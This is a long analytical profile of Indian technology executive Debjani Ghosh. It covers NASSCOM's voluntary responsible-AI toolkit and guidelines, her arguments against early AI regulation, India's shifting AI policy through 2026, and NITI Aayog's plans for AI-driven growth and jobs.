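# Debjani Ghosh on responsible AI and India's AI policy

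## From Intel to NASSCOM: responsible AI as a voluntary industry practice, 2018–2023

Debjani Ghosh is an Indian technology executive and policy adviser. She led NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, from April 2018 to November 2024, and is now a Distinguished Fellow at NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank. Neither job gave her the power to make binding rules, so she has influenced how India builds and governs AI through persuasion, voluntary codes and published plans.

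The National Association of Software and Service Companies (NASSCOM) represents large Indian companies such as Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), smaller firms and start-ups, and the many foreign companies that operate in India. Chambers, in *Trends and Developments*, classes it as a non-government body that works with the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. It can lobby ministers, convene competitors and publish guidance, but it cannot fine anyone. By Ghosh's account, NASSCOM worked with the government early in the pandemic to change a regulation that hindered home working, and an industry of more than five million people moved 90% of its workforce home within ten days.

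NITI Aayog is a government body, but it does not make law either. It wrote India's national AI strategy of June 2018. According to CeRAI's *Responsible AI Policy*, the strategy called for a balance between protecting citizens and leaving research free. Parliament, the ministries and regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India make binding rules.

Ghosh often refers to two government ideas in her statements on AI. Viksit Bharat, or "Developed India", is the goal of making India a developed country by 2047. Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems, such as Aadhaar for identity and UPI for payments, on which others build services. Ghosh has called the Indian platforms "digital highways", meaning that the state builds them and companies compete to offer services on them.

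Ghosh's background is in sales and marketing. She joined Intel in 1996, straight from an MBA, when the chipmaker's Indian office had five people, and later ran its South Asian business for about five years. According to NASSCOM's official biography, *Debjani Ghosh*, she was the first woman to lead Intel India and later the first to lead NASSCOM. She is also chief architect of NITI Aayog's Frontier Tech Hub, which studies emerging technologies.

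### Why a trade association took up responsible AI

Responsible AI means building and using AI under principles such as fairness, safety, transparency and accountability. In a 2023 Deloitte podcast, *Ignite your AI curiosity with Debjani Ghosh*, Ghosh explained why an industry lobby should care about it. Deloitte had helped write NASSCOM's responsible-AI materials, so the interviewer was not hostile. "Trust is going to make or break this industry," Ghosh said, and she wanted to know how responsible practice could go from a compliance matter to a competitive advantage. She argued that companies should not wait for a regulator: "You have to take the first step."

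The argument is commercial first and ethical second. A firm that sells AI systems needs customers to trust them, and a firm that earns that trust early has an advantage over its rivals. Ghosh also argued for working through an association, because companies already had what she called "pockets of excellence" and could spare each other the same mistakes by sharing what had worked and what had failed. She left room for law as well. In the same interview she described her role as asking whether India was doing enough to self-regulate "and also to regulate as a country", though she would later argue against regulating early.

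The association's tools rest on her view of bias. She doubted that anyone could eradicate bias, since people carry it without knowing. She proposed to "hold up the mirror" by putting checkpoints at every stage of a system's life, from design to marketing, so that people would notice their biases in time. She believed that most of them would then correct themselves. That premise is hopeful, and it fits an engineer who never noticed a skewed sample much better than a company that has noticed the skew and profits from it.

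### The Resource Kit and Hub

NASSCOM launched its Responsible AI Hub and Resource Kit in October 2022. Gupta's *Industry body Nasscom launches responsible AI hub and resource kit* lists the partners as Fractal Analytics, Microsoft, Deloitte, TCS and IBM Research. The Hub is a standing programme of training and policy work, and NASSCOM's *Responsible AI Hub* page lists its audience as AI companies and start-ups, universities, government departments and development agencies. The Kit is a set of free documents for businesses in any sector, including a technical guide for designers of AI systems and a governance framework with a risk-scoring tool. On its launch page, NASSCOM described the Kit's contents as "self-regulation guidance and tools". The three-hour launch event drew more than 90 people in person and 440 online.

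The Kit had some official backing. OpenGov Asia reported that Abhishek Singh, head of the government's National e-Governance Division, launched it. The documents are on INDIAai, the national AI portal that the IT ministry, Singh's division and NASSCOM set up.

Ghosh gave the opening address that day, and the World Economic Forum's profile page, *Debjani Ghosh*, credits her guidance for the priority NASSCOM gave the project. She is not among the thirty contributors named in the technical volume, INDIAai's *Responsible AI Architect's Guide*. Seven of them came from NASSCOM and twenty-three from the five partner companies. The guide's contact person is Raj Shekhar, then NASSCOM's responsible-AI lead. The partners' influence is clear in the guide's content, since much of the software it recommends comes from IBM or Microsoft, and its case studies come from IBM, Microsoft and Fractal.

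### A credit-scoring model, step by step

The guide divides an AI project into seven stages: impact assessment, data collection, prototyping, testing, building for production, deployment and monitoring. One of its worked examples, a bank that uses a model to approve or refuse loans, shows how the Kit would work in practice.

Before writing any code, the lender lists the people its model could harm. The most obvious danger is an "allocation harm", the unfair distribution of money or opportunity. The guide's example is a lending system biased against one gender. If the lender cannot remove a harm, it should plan a way for applicants to complain, and it may decide to hold the product back.

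Next comes the scoring. INDIAai's *Risk Identification and Assessment Tool* offers a library of 43 common risks, among them biased training data, models that stop working as conditions change, and opaque models that unfairly shut some groups out of services. The lender picks the risks that apply and rates each from 1 to 5 for impact and again for likelihood. The risk score is the product of the two:

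risk score = impact × likelihood

If the staff rate biased training data 4 for impact and 4 for likelihood (a probability of 61–80%), the risk score is 16. Scores of 15 or more are high, 10 to 14 are medium, and below 10 are low. The lender then plots its risks on a coloured chart, with bubbles showing how quickly each could take effect and how poorly prepared the company is.

The weak point is the impact rating, which equals the highest of seven measures: revenue, gross margin, recurring revenue, growth, regulatory compliance, brand sentiment and information security. The list of risks includes people wrongly refused a loan, but none of the seven measures directly counts the harm to them. That harm affects the rating only if it loses the lender money, harms its reputation or causes trouble with a regulator, and the lender defines its own scales for all of these. A company should ensure that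 a high-risk system is "discarded and/or closely monitored", so a project with a high score can continue under close monitoring.

The technical stages are stricter. When the lender gathers data, it checks whether its past borrowers resemble the people who will now apply, and it collects no more than the model needs. It also looks for proxies, such as a PIN code (the Indian postal code), which can indicate membership of a disadvantaged community even if the lender has deleted every direct mention of community. It documents where the data came from and what its staff changed.

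As an easy first step in testing, the guide suggests rerunning existing accuracy tests on minority applicants only. A large gap in performance suggests that the training data lacked variety or was biased. The lender can then compare approval rates between groups. If the model approves 60 of every 100 men and 42 of every 100 women, the ratio is 0.7, and someone has to explain it. To test fairness towards individuals, staff change one detail, such as the applicant's gender, and see whether the decision changes.

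Different people need different explanations of the model. The data scientist wants to understand its overall logic, to be sure that it doesn't rely on a coincidence. The loan officer wants the reasons for one decision. The applicant wants to know what would have changed the answer, for example that the bank would have approved the loan if her income had been $10,000 higher.

The lender then builds these checks into its software pipeline, so every new version of the model must pass them. After launch, it keeps a channel for complaints and monitors for drift, the slow divergence between the applicants in the training data and current applicants. The monitoring may include an outside audit, or the lender may assess itself.

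This would be a real help to a conscientious lender, and few Indian firms had anything as concrete in 2022. One of the guide's case studies shows more clearly how self-assessment works. During the pandemic, Fractal worked with a drone maker to detect breaches of social distancing from live video, for use by public authorities. It blurred the figures on screen, encrypted identities and logged each access. But Fractal was also the one that judged the project to be good for society.

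### The generative AI guidelines of June 2023

ChatGPT appeared within weeks of the Kit's launch, and on 5 June 2023 NASSCOM followed the Kit with guidelines on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video). MediaNama noted in *NASSCOM issues guidelines on research, development and use of Generative AI* (2023) that India had no AI-specific law at the time and no plan for one. NASSCOM (2023) cites UNESCO's and the OECD's AI principles, NITI Aayog's responsible-AI paper and its own Kit.

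The guidelines' stated aim is a common understanding of "normative obligations" among everyone who studies, builds or uses the technology, according to the passage reproduced in Law.asia's *Nasscom releases guidelines to define AI frameworks*. The harms listed there include misinformation, intellectual property infringement, loss of privacy and the spread of bias. IT Voice's *Nasscom releases guidelines for responsible AI aimed at researchers, developers and users* adds large-scale disruption of lives and livelihoods, and Fox Mandal's *NASSCOM Unveils Guidelines For Generative AI* adds academic plagiarism.

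Researchers should disclose their projects' goals, motives, methods, datasets and tools, audit how they collect data, and publish openly where they can. Developers have the most demanding duties. They should assess risks thoroughly, maintain internal oversight throughout a system's life, test models in regulated environments, audit them for harmful bias, and follow data-protection and copyright rules when training them. They should also disclose the sources of their data and algorithms, and non-proprietary information about what a system can and cannot do. *Regulating AI*, a Business Standard editorial on these duties, said the disclosures "should be mandatory". There is an exception where disclosure would endanger public safety. Developers should also be able to explain outputs and offer a way to raise grievances. Users' duties are more general. Communications Today summarised the standard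 for all three groups as reasonable caution, foresight, transparency and accountability.

NASSCOM consulted companies, academics and civil-society representatives on the draft, and its chair, Anant Maheshwari of Microsoft India, publicly backed the result. Anivar Aravind, a public-interest technologist in Bengaluru, told Frontline that it was a good step for an industry to write its own principles, but that the rollout needed more attention because India's datasets were limited and the potential for bias was higher.

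Despite the talk of obligations, the guidelines set no penalty for firms that ignored them. Data-protection and copyright law applied to those firms as before. MediaNama wondered how companies would implement the guidelines, "if at all".

### Uptake

In October and November 2023, NASSCOM surveyed 535 senior executives for *The State of Responsible AI in India 2023* (2023). When asked to rate their own companies, 29% reported mature responsible AI practices and policies, 29% formal first steps, 31% basic awareness without a strategy, and 10% nothing at all. Among the companies rated mature, 55% had an internal AI ethics board. Executives most often named a lack of good data as the main obstacle (33%), ahead of a shortage of skilled people (26%) and uncertainty about regulation (23%).

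Ghosh's comment on the survey, unlike the report, is in her own words. Business Standard quoted her on responsible AI's "pivotal role in solidifying brand integrity", which repeats the argument that responsible AI is a competitive advantage.

The association repeated the exercise two years later with 574 executives. The Tribune's *30% Indian businesses have responsible AI practices* reported strong momentum, with small firms "gaining ground". The new figures are less encouraging when compared with the earlier ones.

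| Share of companies | 2023 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Mature practices, all companies | 29% | 30% |
| Formal steps under way, all companies | 29% | 45% |
| Mature, large enterprises | 43% | 46% |
| Mature, small and medium-sized firms | 28% | 20% |
| Mature, start-ups | 19% | 16% |
| Mature, banking and finance | 38% | 35% |
| Mature, technology, media and telecoms | 30% | 31% |
| Mature, healthcare | 21% | 18% |

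More companies had started work on responsible AI, but the share that said they had finished hardly changed. That share fell among small and medium-sized firms, though only 64 of them answered in 2023 and the drop may be due to chance. NASSCOM recruited its 2023 respondents through a public call and at its own events, so companies interested in the subject were probably over-represented. The maturity figures in both surveys are self-reported, and they can't show whether the Kit or the guidelines changed what any company did or whether loan applicants got fairer decisions.

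### The enforcement objection

Civil-society groups have made this point about voluntary codes in general. Amlan Mohanty, who interviewed more than a dozen experts for a 2025 paper on AI self-regulation published by IIT Madras, reports the critics' view that such codes are self-serving and unlikely to change harmful conduct because nobody holds the companies to account. They point to how firms already handle personal data and bias against marginalised groups. Many see some use in voluntary codes, but only alongside binding rules.

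NASSCOM answers that voluntary practice builds public trust and prepares companies for eventual regulation, a case it made in *The Developer's Playbook for Responsible AI in India*, a follow-up published in November 2024. Industry voices in Mohanty's paper add that flexible codes can keep pace with the technology, while statutes would lag behind it. The argument has some merit, since a bank that already tests its models for bias will adapt to a fairness law faster than one that has never looked. But it doesn't address the critics' concern about companies that don't take part.

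Mohanty supports self-regulation but concludes that it is unlikely to work without added incentives. He suggests that the government make voluntary commitments a condition of public contracts, or of grants under the IndiaAI Mission, its five-year AI programme. This is a problem for Ghosh's original case, because companies would not need government incentives to earn trust if the market already rewarded them for it. The market probably does reward them when the buyer is a large corporate client that can inspect a system and switch suppliers, but a loan applicant rejected by a model she has never heard of can't do either.

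## Her case against early AI regulation, and what happened after it

In February 2024, eight months after NASSCOM published its guidelines on generative AI, Ghosh told an audience in New Delhi that India could waste its AI potential by focusing too much on regulation. Medial's *Excessive focus on regulation will hamper India’s AI potential*, a news aggregator's listing, credits the report of her speech to the Economic Times. CIOTechOutlook's *Overemphasis on Regulation Could Impede India's AI Growth* (2024), a trade-press account, quotes her at greater length.

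Ghosh said that "the best way to distract the government is to get them focused on regulation," and she expected officials to need "years and years" to work out what to do. She also doubted that anyone was ready to write the rules, saying that "none of us know what to regulate, because AI is changing on us." And she thought that fear was delaying deployment. She cited an IBM report that fewer than 35% of companies worldwide were using AI effectively, a figure she called "terribly low", and argued that people who fear AI don't get round to asking how to make it work at scale.

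Her conclusion was milder than the headlines suggested. She said India had to have a governance framework but expected any rules not to last long: "At best you can regulate for the next five months." She wanted regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under a regulator's supervision, to become a normal form of regulation instead of a side experiment.

The following month, in Chen's interview for DIGITIMES Asia, *End the AI hype and get deploying, says India's NASSCOM President*, she said that growth depends on labour and productivity. A country with an ageing workforce therefore has to raise productivity, she argued, and AI won't raise it while companies are still running pilots. She objected in particular to governments that approached regulation through existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. She accepted that something bad could happen, but she wanted governments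 to start from the opportunity, "with the right oversight", which she didn't define. She offered India's digital public infrastructure as a model, and added that she was speaking for herself and not for NASSCOM.

The premise about fear has the least evidence. The IBM figure covers companies worldwide and doesn't explain why they were slow, and India had no AI law in early 2024 that could have held its own companies back. Ghosh could reply that talk of regulation scares firms before any law exists, but uncertainty about future rules scares them too, and some executives named it as an obstacle in NASSCOM's 2023 survey. Rules can also help a market grow. Mohanty and Sahu (2024), in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a study for the think tank Carnegie India, note that some people credit the Information Technology Act of 2000 with helping Indian e-commerce take off.

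### The March 2024 advisory

At a NASSCOM event the same month as Ghosh's speech, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for IT, promised a draft framework for regulating AI by June or July 2024, according to CDO Magazine's *India to Get Draft AI Regulations by Mid-2024* (2024). On 27 February, NASSCOM held a closed-door workshop for officials on the harms of synthetic media (AI-generated images, audio and video). Industry experts explained how to detect malicious examples, NASSCOM (2024) reported in its policy newsletter.

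Three days later the IT ministry issued an advisory that went much further. The ministry told platforms to get its "explicit permission" before offering the public "under-tested and unreliable" AI models, and to guard against bias, according to ISAS, a research institute in Singapore. Foreign technology firms questioned whether the scheme could work and what it was for. The ministry had demanded immediate compliance, but it dropped the permission requirement about two weeks later after a backlash from industry, according to Pattanaik's *From Guidelines to Law* (2026). A replacement advisory was still in force that November. One official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that the original advisory resulted from another agency's influence and was not the ministry's own idea.

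The episode partly supports Ghosh's case. The phrase "under-tested and unreliable" did not specify how much testing was enough, and the ministry would have had to judge models without the necessary technical staff. But it could have avoided both problems without knowing how AI would develop, for example by asking companies to publish their test results. Regulation also did not take up all of the government's attention. In the same month as the advisory, it approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 1.25 billion US dollars.

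### The guidelines of November 2025

Ghosh was closer to right about how long it would take. By November 2024 a government subcommittee had drafted a report on AI regulation, but the government had not published it. The subcommittee considered licensing the companies that build or supply AI, and regulating particular uses of it. According to Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, the subcommittee preferred to begin with the uses. In July 2025 the IT ministry appointed another committee to draft a framework and told it to draw on existing laws, according to PIB, the government's press office. The framework appeared that November, 21 months after Chandrasekhar's promise.

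The Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) came close to what Ghosh had asked for. The guidelines rely on existing laws, such as the IT Act and the data-protection act, to address deepfakes and the unauthorised use of data. One of the lead authors told the German broadcaster DW that India's approach "favors self-regulation and voluntary measures", and contrasted it with the strict obligations in the EU's AI Act. The foreword begins with Aadhaar and UPI, the kind of shared system that Ghosh had held up as a model. The committee went beyond her 2024 remarks in one respect. It expected the government to review its laws eventually and fix the gaps, particularly in the rules for platforms that carry other people's content, and it proposed a permanent group across ministries to steer AI policy, as Sharma (2025) reported in *Panel proposes AI regulatory framework*.

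The resemblance alone is poor evidence of her influence, because so many people held the same view. None of the industry representatives Mohanty and Sahu spoke to in 2024 wanted a separate AI law, and most of the activists, academics and lawyers agreed that India should not adopt a comprehensive one yet. The study also recommended a light-touch, voluntary approach. DW names the lead author as Amal Mohanty, who is probably Amlan Mohanty, one of the study's two authors.

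### Does uncertainty count against all rules?

Mohanty and Sahu held seventeen interviews and many more discussions with officials, executives, lawyers and academics. The people they spoke to agreed on little beyond the question of a comprehensive law. They disagreed about whether AI's risks were new, whether existing laws could handle them, and whether companies could regulate themselves. One scholar called the claim that regulation stifles innovation a "convenient oversimplification" that benefits established companies. Some executives thought the industry's recent generative AI guidelines had failed because they were "too broad in scope", which weakens the case for voluntary codes as an alternative to law.

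Much of the study still supports Ghosh. Interviewees said that the state lacked technical expertise and investigative powers, and that it enforced existing rules inconsistently. Nobody had comprehensively assessed AI's risks in India. The European Commission put the cost of complying with its AI Act at between €1.6 billion and €3.3 billion, but there was no estimate for an Indian equivalent. A detailed Indian law in 2024 would therefore have involved a lot of guesswork.

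But people can be unsure how AI will develop and still know which harms they want to prevent. A post on NASSCOM's community site separates generative AI harms that existing law already covers, such as fraud, impersonation and defamation, from new ones, such as easy access to harmful information. Anyone who can draw up that list has a fair idea of what to regulate. A rule that specifies a model's size or a testing method may be out of date within a year. Mohanty and Sahu suggest that India consider a right to object to automated decisions and a right to compensation for the misuse of AI. These rights would last much longer, because neither depends on how the software works.

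Pattanaik describes a widow in Hyderabad who lost her family's subsidised rice because a computer system confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. Telangana's welfare platform, Samagra Vedika, dropped thousands of families, who then had to prove that they were poor. No law required an official to check the computer's decision. Lawmakers could have written that requirement without forecasting anything about AI. It would also have bound the state, whereas Pattanaik points out that nearly all of India's existing rules apply to platforms and private companies.

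Some people take uncertainty as a reason to act early. Mohanty and Sahu cite a report by a member of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council that treats AI as a "complex adaptive system" that requires "proactive regulatory intervention". Sanjeev Sanyal, a member of the same council, argued in June 2026 that AI is uncertain and complex and that governments should control it accordingly. He said that strict rules alone would not stop its mistakes and that the people involved in AI would have to take responsibility, according to the Punjabi-language newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026). Kumar (2024), in *Regulation.ai@India*, went further than either and called for comprehensive regulation without delay. He noted that India had taken nearly five years longer than the EU to put its data-protection law into effect.

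The Carnegie study proposes a compromise. Companies would regulate themselves for the next six to twelve months, while new legal provisions would let the government impose duties such as testing, audits or human oversight if evidence of harm appeared. Parliament would settle these powers early, and regulators could revise the details as often as needed, which would be every five months if Ghosh was right about the pace of change. The compromise answers most of her objection. Its weakness is that the government would have to wait for evidence of harm, while the academics in the study wanted regulators to intervene where AI could cause irreversible harm. The six to twelve months had run out by November 2025, when the guidelines again relied on voluntary measures.

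### The turn towards legislation in 2026

In December 2025, the Indian government still preferred to rely on existing laws as far as possible, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026). India's first binding rules specifically for AI came in February 2026, when the government amended its IT rules to require labels on deepfakes. Platforms must also remove synthetic content within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). The same article reports that S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, said in July that existing law had been adequate so far but that a separate AI law was probably now due.

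Krishnan said that thinking had changed abroad too. In an interview covered by IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026), he said the United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation but was now restricting access to some of the most capable AI models. Rajiv Gauba, a member of NITI Aayog, where Ghosh now works, said in October that policymakers did not have to choose between regulation and growth. He also warned against excessive or badly designed rules, according to IANS's *Regulatory frameworks need to evolve with rapidly changing environment* (2026).

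On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that safety would be its most important subject and that he spoke at length about deepfakes. Two weeks later he said that AI's risks now justified a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Commentators had already been pressing for one. In September, the Hindustan Times opinion piece *The door is open* (2026) urged the government to use the opportunity to shape AI safety, and Pattanaik wanted an act that borrowed the EU's risk-based design and held the state to the same standard as business.

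The consultation paper had not appeared by 6 December. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Ghosh made nearly the same argument in 2024. It may be a good reason to delay the paper another month, but as a general principle it would postpone regulation indefinitely, since AI development shows no sign of stopping.

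### Resilience and common standards

Ghosh's most recent detailed remarks on misuse come from a talk she gave to senior civil servants at their training academy in Mussoorie on 8 April 2026. The source, *The Decade That Will Decide Everything* (Anand S, 2026), is an attendee's account that quotes her at length. It wrongly names IESA as the industry body she is best known for leading, so it may be inexact on other points too.

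She told the officials that she had stopped using the word "cybersecurity", because nobody could now prevent every attack. "You know bad usage is going to happen," she said, and what mattered was how a country recovered from it. The threats in the account include attacks on power grids, personalised disinformation, bioweapons and the collapse of today's encryption.

She thought that India's greatest weakness was its lack of common technical standards. When she asked how many people in the room bought technology to their own department's standards, every hand went up. She argued that systems bought that way can't work together, and that this increases vulnerabilities "100x", a figure for which Anand S gives no source. Her general point is sound enough, because if two departments use the same data formats, one can take over the other's work after an attack, and engineers who find a flaw can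 fix it in both places. But a flaw in a shared component also exposes both departments to attack.

This advice is hard to reconcile with her 2024 position, because a common standard for government purchases is a rule that someone has to write while the technology is still changing. She also told the officials that their current policies would determine what happened to India in ten years' time. When one of them asked whether India should wait to see which technologies succeeded, she said waiting would all but guarantee that Indians remained consumers. So she treated uncertainty as a reason to hold back on regulation but not on investment. The difference is defensible, since a failed investment mostly costs money while a bad law can hamper a whole industry. But governments can withdraw bad rules, as the IT ministry did after about two weeks in 2024.

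Resilience makes sense for damage that people can repair. A bank can restore its records from a backup, and a city can restart its power grid. Resilience is much less useful against an engineered pathogen, because recovering from an epidemic doesn't bring back the people who died. Ghosh raised this danger herself, warning that "the future of warfare is biowarfare". She asked how to govern technology that can both cure and create disease, and said, "We need to think from now." She apparently did not expect recovery to be enough in that case.

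Smaller harms can also be permanent for the people who suffer them. Telangana could correct its records, but the widow's family could not get back the meals they had missed. They needed an official to check the match before the rice stopped, or a quick appeal during which they kept receiving rice. A department can recover from an error without offering either safeguard.

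## Plans for growth and jobs at the Frontier Tech Hub, 2024–2026

When Ghosh warned the civil servants in Mussoorie against waiting to see which technologies succeeded, she already had several investment plans from the Frontier Tech Hub to show them. NITI Aayog's web page for the unit, *NITI Frontier Tech Hub*, gives the Hub's purpose as anticipating "mega technology shifts" and assessing how ready India is to use them for growth, supply chains and national security. The Hub aims to be a "trusted partner" to ministries and state governments. It lists thirteen staff, including a lieutenant colonel and a programme architect on secondment from industry.

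A team that size can't model a whole economy, so it relies on outside partners. The Hub worked with Deloitte and the business association CII on its manufacturing roadmap, according to Governance Now's *NITI Aayog unveils manufacturing roadmap*. McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and NASSCOM have helped with other plans. These partners know things about AI adoption that a ministry doesn't. They or their clients also stand to gain from the plans' recommendations, such as tax deductions for staff training and faster approvals for technology firms.

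The Hub's work reaches powerful people. According to Anand S, it sends the Prime Minister's Office a survey of coming technologies every six months. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *NITI Aayog Launches AI Roadmap to Power 8% Growth Ambition* reports that finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman stressed the urgency of nationwide adoption when the Hub released its AI growth report. The Mainstream's *NITI Aayog unveils 10-year plan to grow India's tech services sector* reports that the commerce minister unveiled the Hub's technology services roadmap with the IT ministry's top civil servant present.

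### Closing the growth gap

The Hub published NITI Aayog's growth report, *AI for Viksit Bharat*, with McKinsey in September 2025. According to the report, India's GDP would reach $6.6 trillion in 2035 at the current growth rate of 5.7% a year. The government wants 8% growth, which would bring GDP to $8.3 trillion, and the report says AI could provide most of the additional $1.7 trillion.

Faster adoption of AI across industries would close 30–35% of the gap, or $500–600 billion. Using generative AI in research and development would close at least 20–30%, and new kinds of technology services another 15–20%. Together these would close 65–85% of the gap, or roughly $1.1–1.4 trillion, so by the report's figures AI alone would not get India to 8%.

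The report concentrates on banking and manufacturing for AI adoption, and on pharmaceuticals and vehicles for research. It proposes that banks test credit models in a shared environment, factories trade production data on a common platform, and scientists sequence more than ten million genomes by 2035. The report estimates that AI adoption would add only 50–55 billion dollars in financial services and 85–100 billion in manufacturing. Together these are about a quarter of the total gain from adoption, and the rest would have to come from sectors the report covers much more briefly.

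The adoption estimate uses a McKinsey model of about 850 occupations and 2,100 work activities. The model estimates how much of each sector's work AI could take over by 2035, given local wages and the cost of the technology. It then treats the people who did that work as extra workers for the same sector:

new output = output per worker × (existing workers + workers freed by AI)

Suppose 100 workers produce one unit each and AI takes over the work of 20 of them. In the model, those 20 find other work in the same sector at the same productivity, so output rises to 120. The report allows for redeployed workers being up to 20% less productive, in which case output would still be at least 116. But if only ten of them found such work, output would be 110. If none did, output would stay at 100, and the benefit would go to whoever saved on wages.

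So the forecast assumes that displaced workers will find new jobs, though people's main worry is that they won't. This is still an open problem in the report's closing pages, where India would have to ensure that displaced workers are "gainfully employed". According to the report, productivity gains must also be matched by new markets, since a factory that can make 20% more still needs buyers for the extra output.

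According to Anand S, Ghosh said in Mussoorie that India should fight for 10% of the value that AI is expected to add to the world economy by 2035. McKinsey puts that value at 17–26 trillion dollars, so her target is 1.7–2.6 trillion. She also cited an estimate of 1.4–1.9 trillion from 18 priority sectors. Comparing the low ends and then the high ends, those sectors would deliver 7–8% of the global total, and only if companies built AI into their everyday work.

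In the same talk, Ghosh said she expected the United States and China to take 80% of the value, which would leave 3.4–5.2 trillion dollars for everyone else. India would need half of that, so the target looks even harder to reach. NITI Aayog's growth report is more ambitious still and puts India's potential share at 10–15%.

### Six million tech jobs or ten million

A month after the growth report, the Hub published NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* with BCG and NASSCOM. The roadmap covers customer service and the technology workforce, including tech staff in other industries.

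| Workforce | 2023 | 2031, business as usual | 2031, if India acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 7.5–8 million | 6 million | 10 million |
| Customer service | 2–2.5 million | 1.8 million | 3.1 million |

Under the roadmap's two scenarios, the tech sector would lose 1.5–2 million jobs or gain 2–2.5 million. Accounts of the roadmap differ because its own figures are inconsistent. The main text says India could add 2 million tech jobs, while Ghosh's foreword says "up to 4 million new opportunities". Four million is the difference between the two tech scenarios, which may be where the number came from. On the losses, Rediff's *AI Threat* (2025) gave a figure of 2 million jobs at risk in its headline, and Free Press Journal's *AI Could Cost India 15–20 Lakh IT Jobs, Warns NITI Aayog Report* (2026) gave a range of 1.5–2 million.

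The scenarios depend on two growth rates. The roadmap expects the IT services industry to grow by 3–9% a year and the price it charges per full-time worker to rise by 5–8%, as AI lets each person do more. Roughly:

growth in jobs = growth in revenue − growth in revenue per worker

The number of jobs falls by 2–5% a year if revenue grows by 3%, and rises by 1–4% if revenue grows by 9%. The first scenario would result from productivity gains, foreign competitors built around AI, and an unstable world economy. In the second, Indian firms win new kinds of work, such as helping drug companies design molecules, and multinationals expand their technology centres in India. Customer service would benefit from software that translates speech or neutralises accents, which would let companies move more call-centre work to India.

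In more than 35 BCG client pilots, AI made software development 10–20% more productive overall, and up to 50–60% more productive for simple applications. Those pilots date from 2025 or earlier, and the tools have improved a lot since, so the gains per worker may well be larger now, which would mean fewer jobs for the same revenue.

The roadmap also shows who would lose work first. One example is Rekha, a junior software tester in Pune who designs and runs test cases, nearly all of which AI can do. Analysing what the client needs and thinking up unusual cases are safer tasks, but junior testers don't get to do them. Aman, who handles first-line technical support in Chennai, could stay employed by moving up to harder support cases, but the roadmap doesn't estimate how many such jobs there would be.

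Its main proposal is an India AI Talent Mission, a single national programme to replace ministries' scattered efforts. The mission would teach AI from school to university, retrain current workers, and attract researchers with grants, better careers and a special visa. India produces fewer than 500 AI-related PhDs a year, and nearly 44% of its top AI researchers work abroad. The mission would also work with the IndiaAI Mission on open data and computing power.

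These are sensible responses to a shortage of experts, but they would help Rekha less. An existing internship programme run with Microsoft enrolled 1.86 million undergraduates, but few finished it. The roadmap also doesn't estimate how much of the difference between 6 million and 10 million jobs the talent mission would account for. Much of that difference depends on foreign clients' spending, which Indian training programmes don't control.

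The roadmap's expert council consisted of executives from IBM, Teleperformance, Infosys, Tech Mahindra, LTIMindtree and BCG, plus one NITI Aayog official. These companies employ many of the people at risk, so they know the work well, but they also decide whom to hire and dismiss. No trade union had a seat on this council or on the councils for the growth report and the technology services roadmap.

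### A 750-billion-dollar industry

That third plan, NITI Aayog's *India's Technology Services* (2026), appeared in February 2026 and covers the part of the growth gap that the September report had left for a separate publication. It sets a target of raising the industry's annual revenue from about 265 billion dollars to 750–850 billion by 2035. Growth would have to exceed 10% a year, but it had slowed to 4–5%. On current trends, the industry would reach 500–580 billion and miss the target by 250–300 billion.

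To make up the difference, the roadmap proposes five new lines of business:

- services that combine people with AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks by itself
- software products sold by subscription
- data centres and AI infrastructure
- research and development for foreign companies
- AI products for Indian customers, in Indian languages

In her foreword, Ghosh says she wants Indian firms, which have traditionally billed clients for hours worked, to charge for results instead. If AI halves the hours a project takes, a firm that bills by the hour earns half as much from it, while a firm with a fixed price keeps the savings, at least until competitors cut their prices. She presented the roadmap as a shared reference, not a "prescriptive blueprint".

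The revenue target also provides a check on the jobs plan. The optimistic jobs scenario more or less requires the industry to double its recent revenue growth rate of 4–5% a year. If revenue grew by 10% a year and revenue per worker by 5–8%, the number of jobs would rise by about 2–5% a year, enough to reach 10 million tech jobs by 2031. If revenue kept growing at the recent rate, employment would stay flat at best and could shrink by nearly 4% a year. The February roadmap still recommended a national talent mission, four months after the jobs roadmap had proposed one.

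### Ghosh's changing view of work

In August 2024, during Ghosh's last months at NASSCOM, the association and Deloitte published a report on AI skills. The problem then was a shortage of trained people. NITI Aayog's jobs roadmap cites NASSCOM figures showing that demand for AI specialists is growing by 25% a year and supply by 15%, with supply already only half of demand. Reskilling solves the problem if it is only a shortage of trained people.

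By 2026 she described the jobs themselves more bleakly. "Data entry operators employed millions. The new jobs don't do that," she told the civil servants, according to Anand S, and called the new jobs "hyper-specialized". She had searched India for an institute that taught haptic engineering, the design of technology that works through touch. She eventually found one with a laboratory, but it didn't teach the subject. The Hub's jobs roadmap lists "neurohaptic engineer" among the new roles.

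She also described a Chinese car factory that needs only about 50 people, and said India couldn't reject that future unless the rest of the world did too.

Ghosh was more hopeful in July, when Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India interviewed her for the podcast episode *India's AI Ambitions and the Road to Viksit Bharat* (2026). She adopted the "human sandwich", an idea she credited to Dan Shipper, in which a person frames the problem and sets the limits, AI does most of the work, and a person checks the result and decides what to make of it. She uses AI this way in her own research and never publishes its output without verifying it. She expects a small share of workers to build AI systems and a large share of white-collar workers to use them, so she wants schools to teach children how to judge a machine's output.

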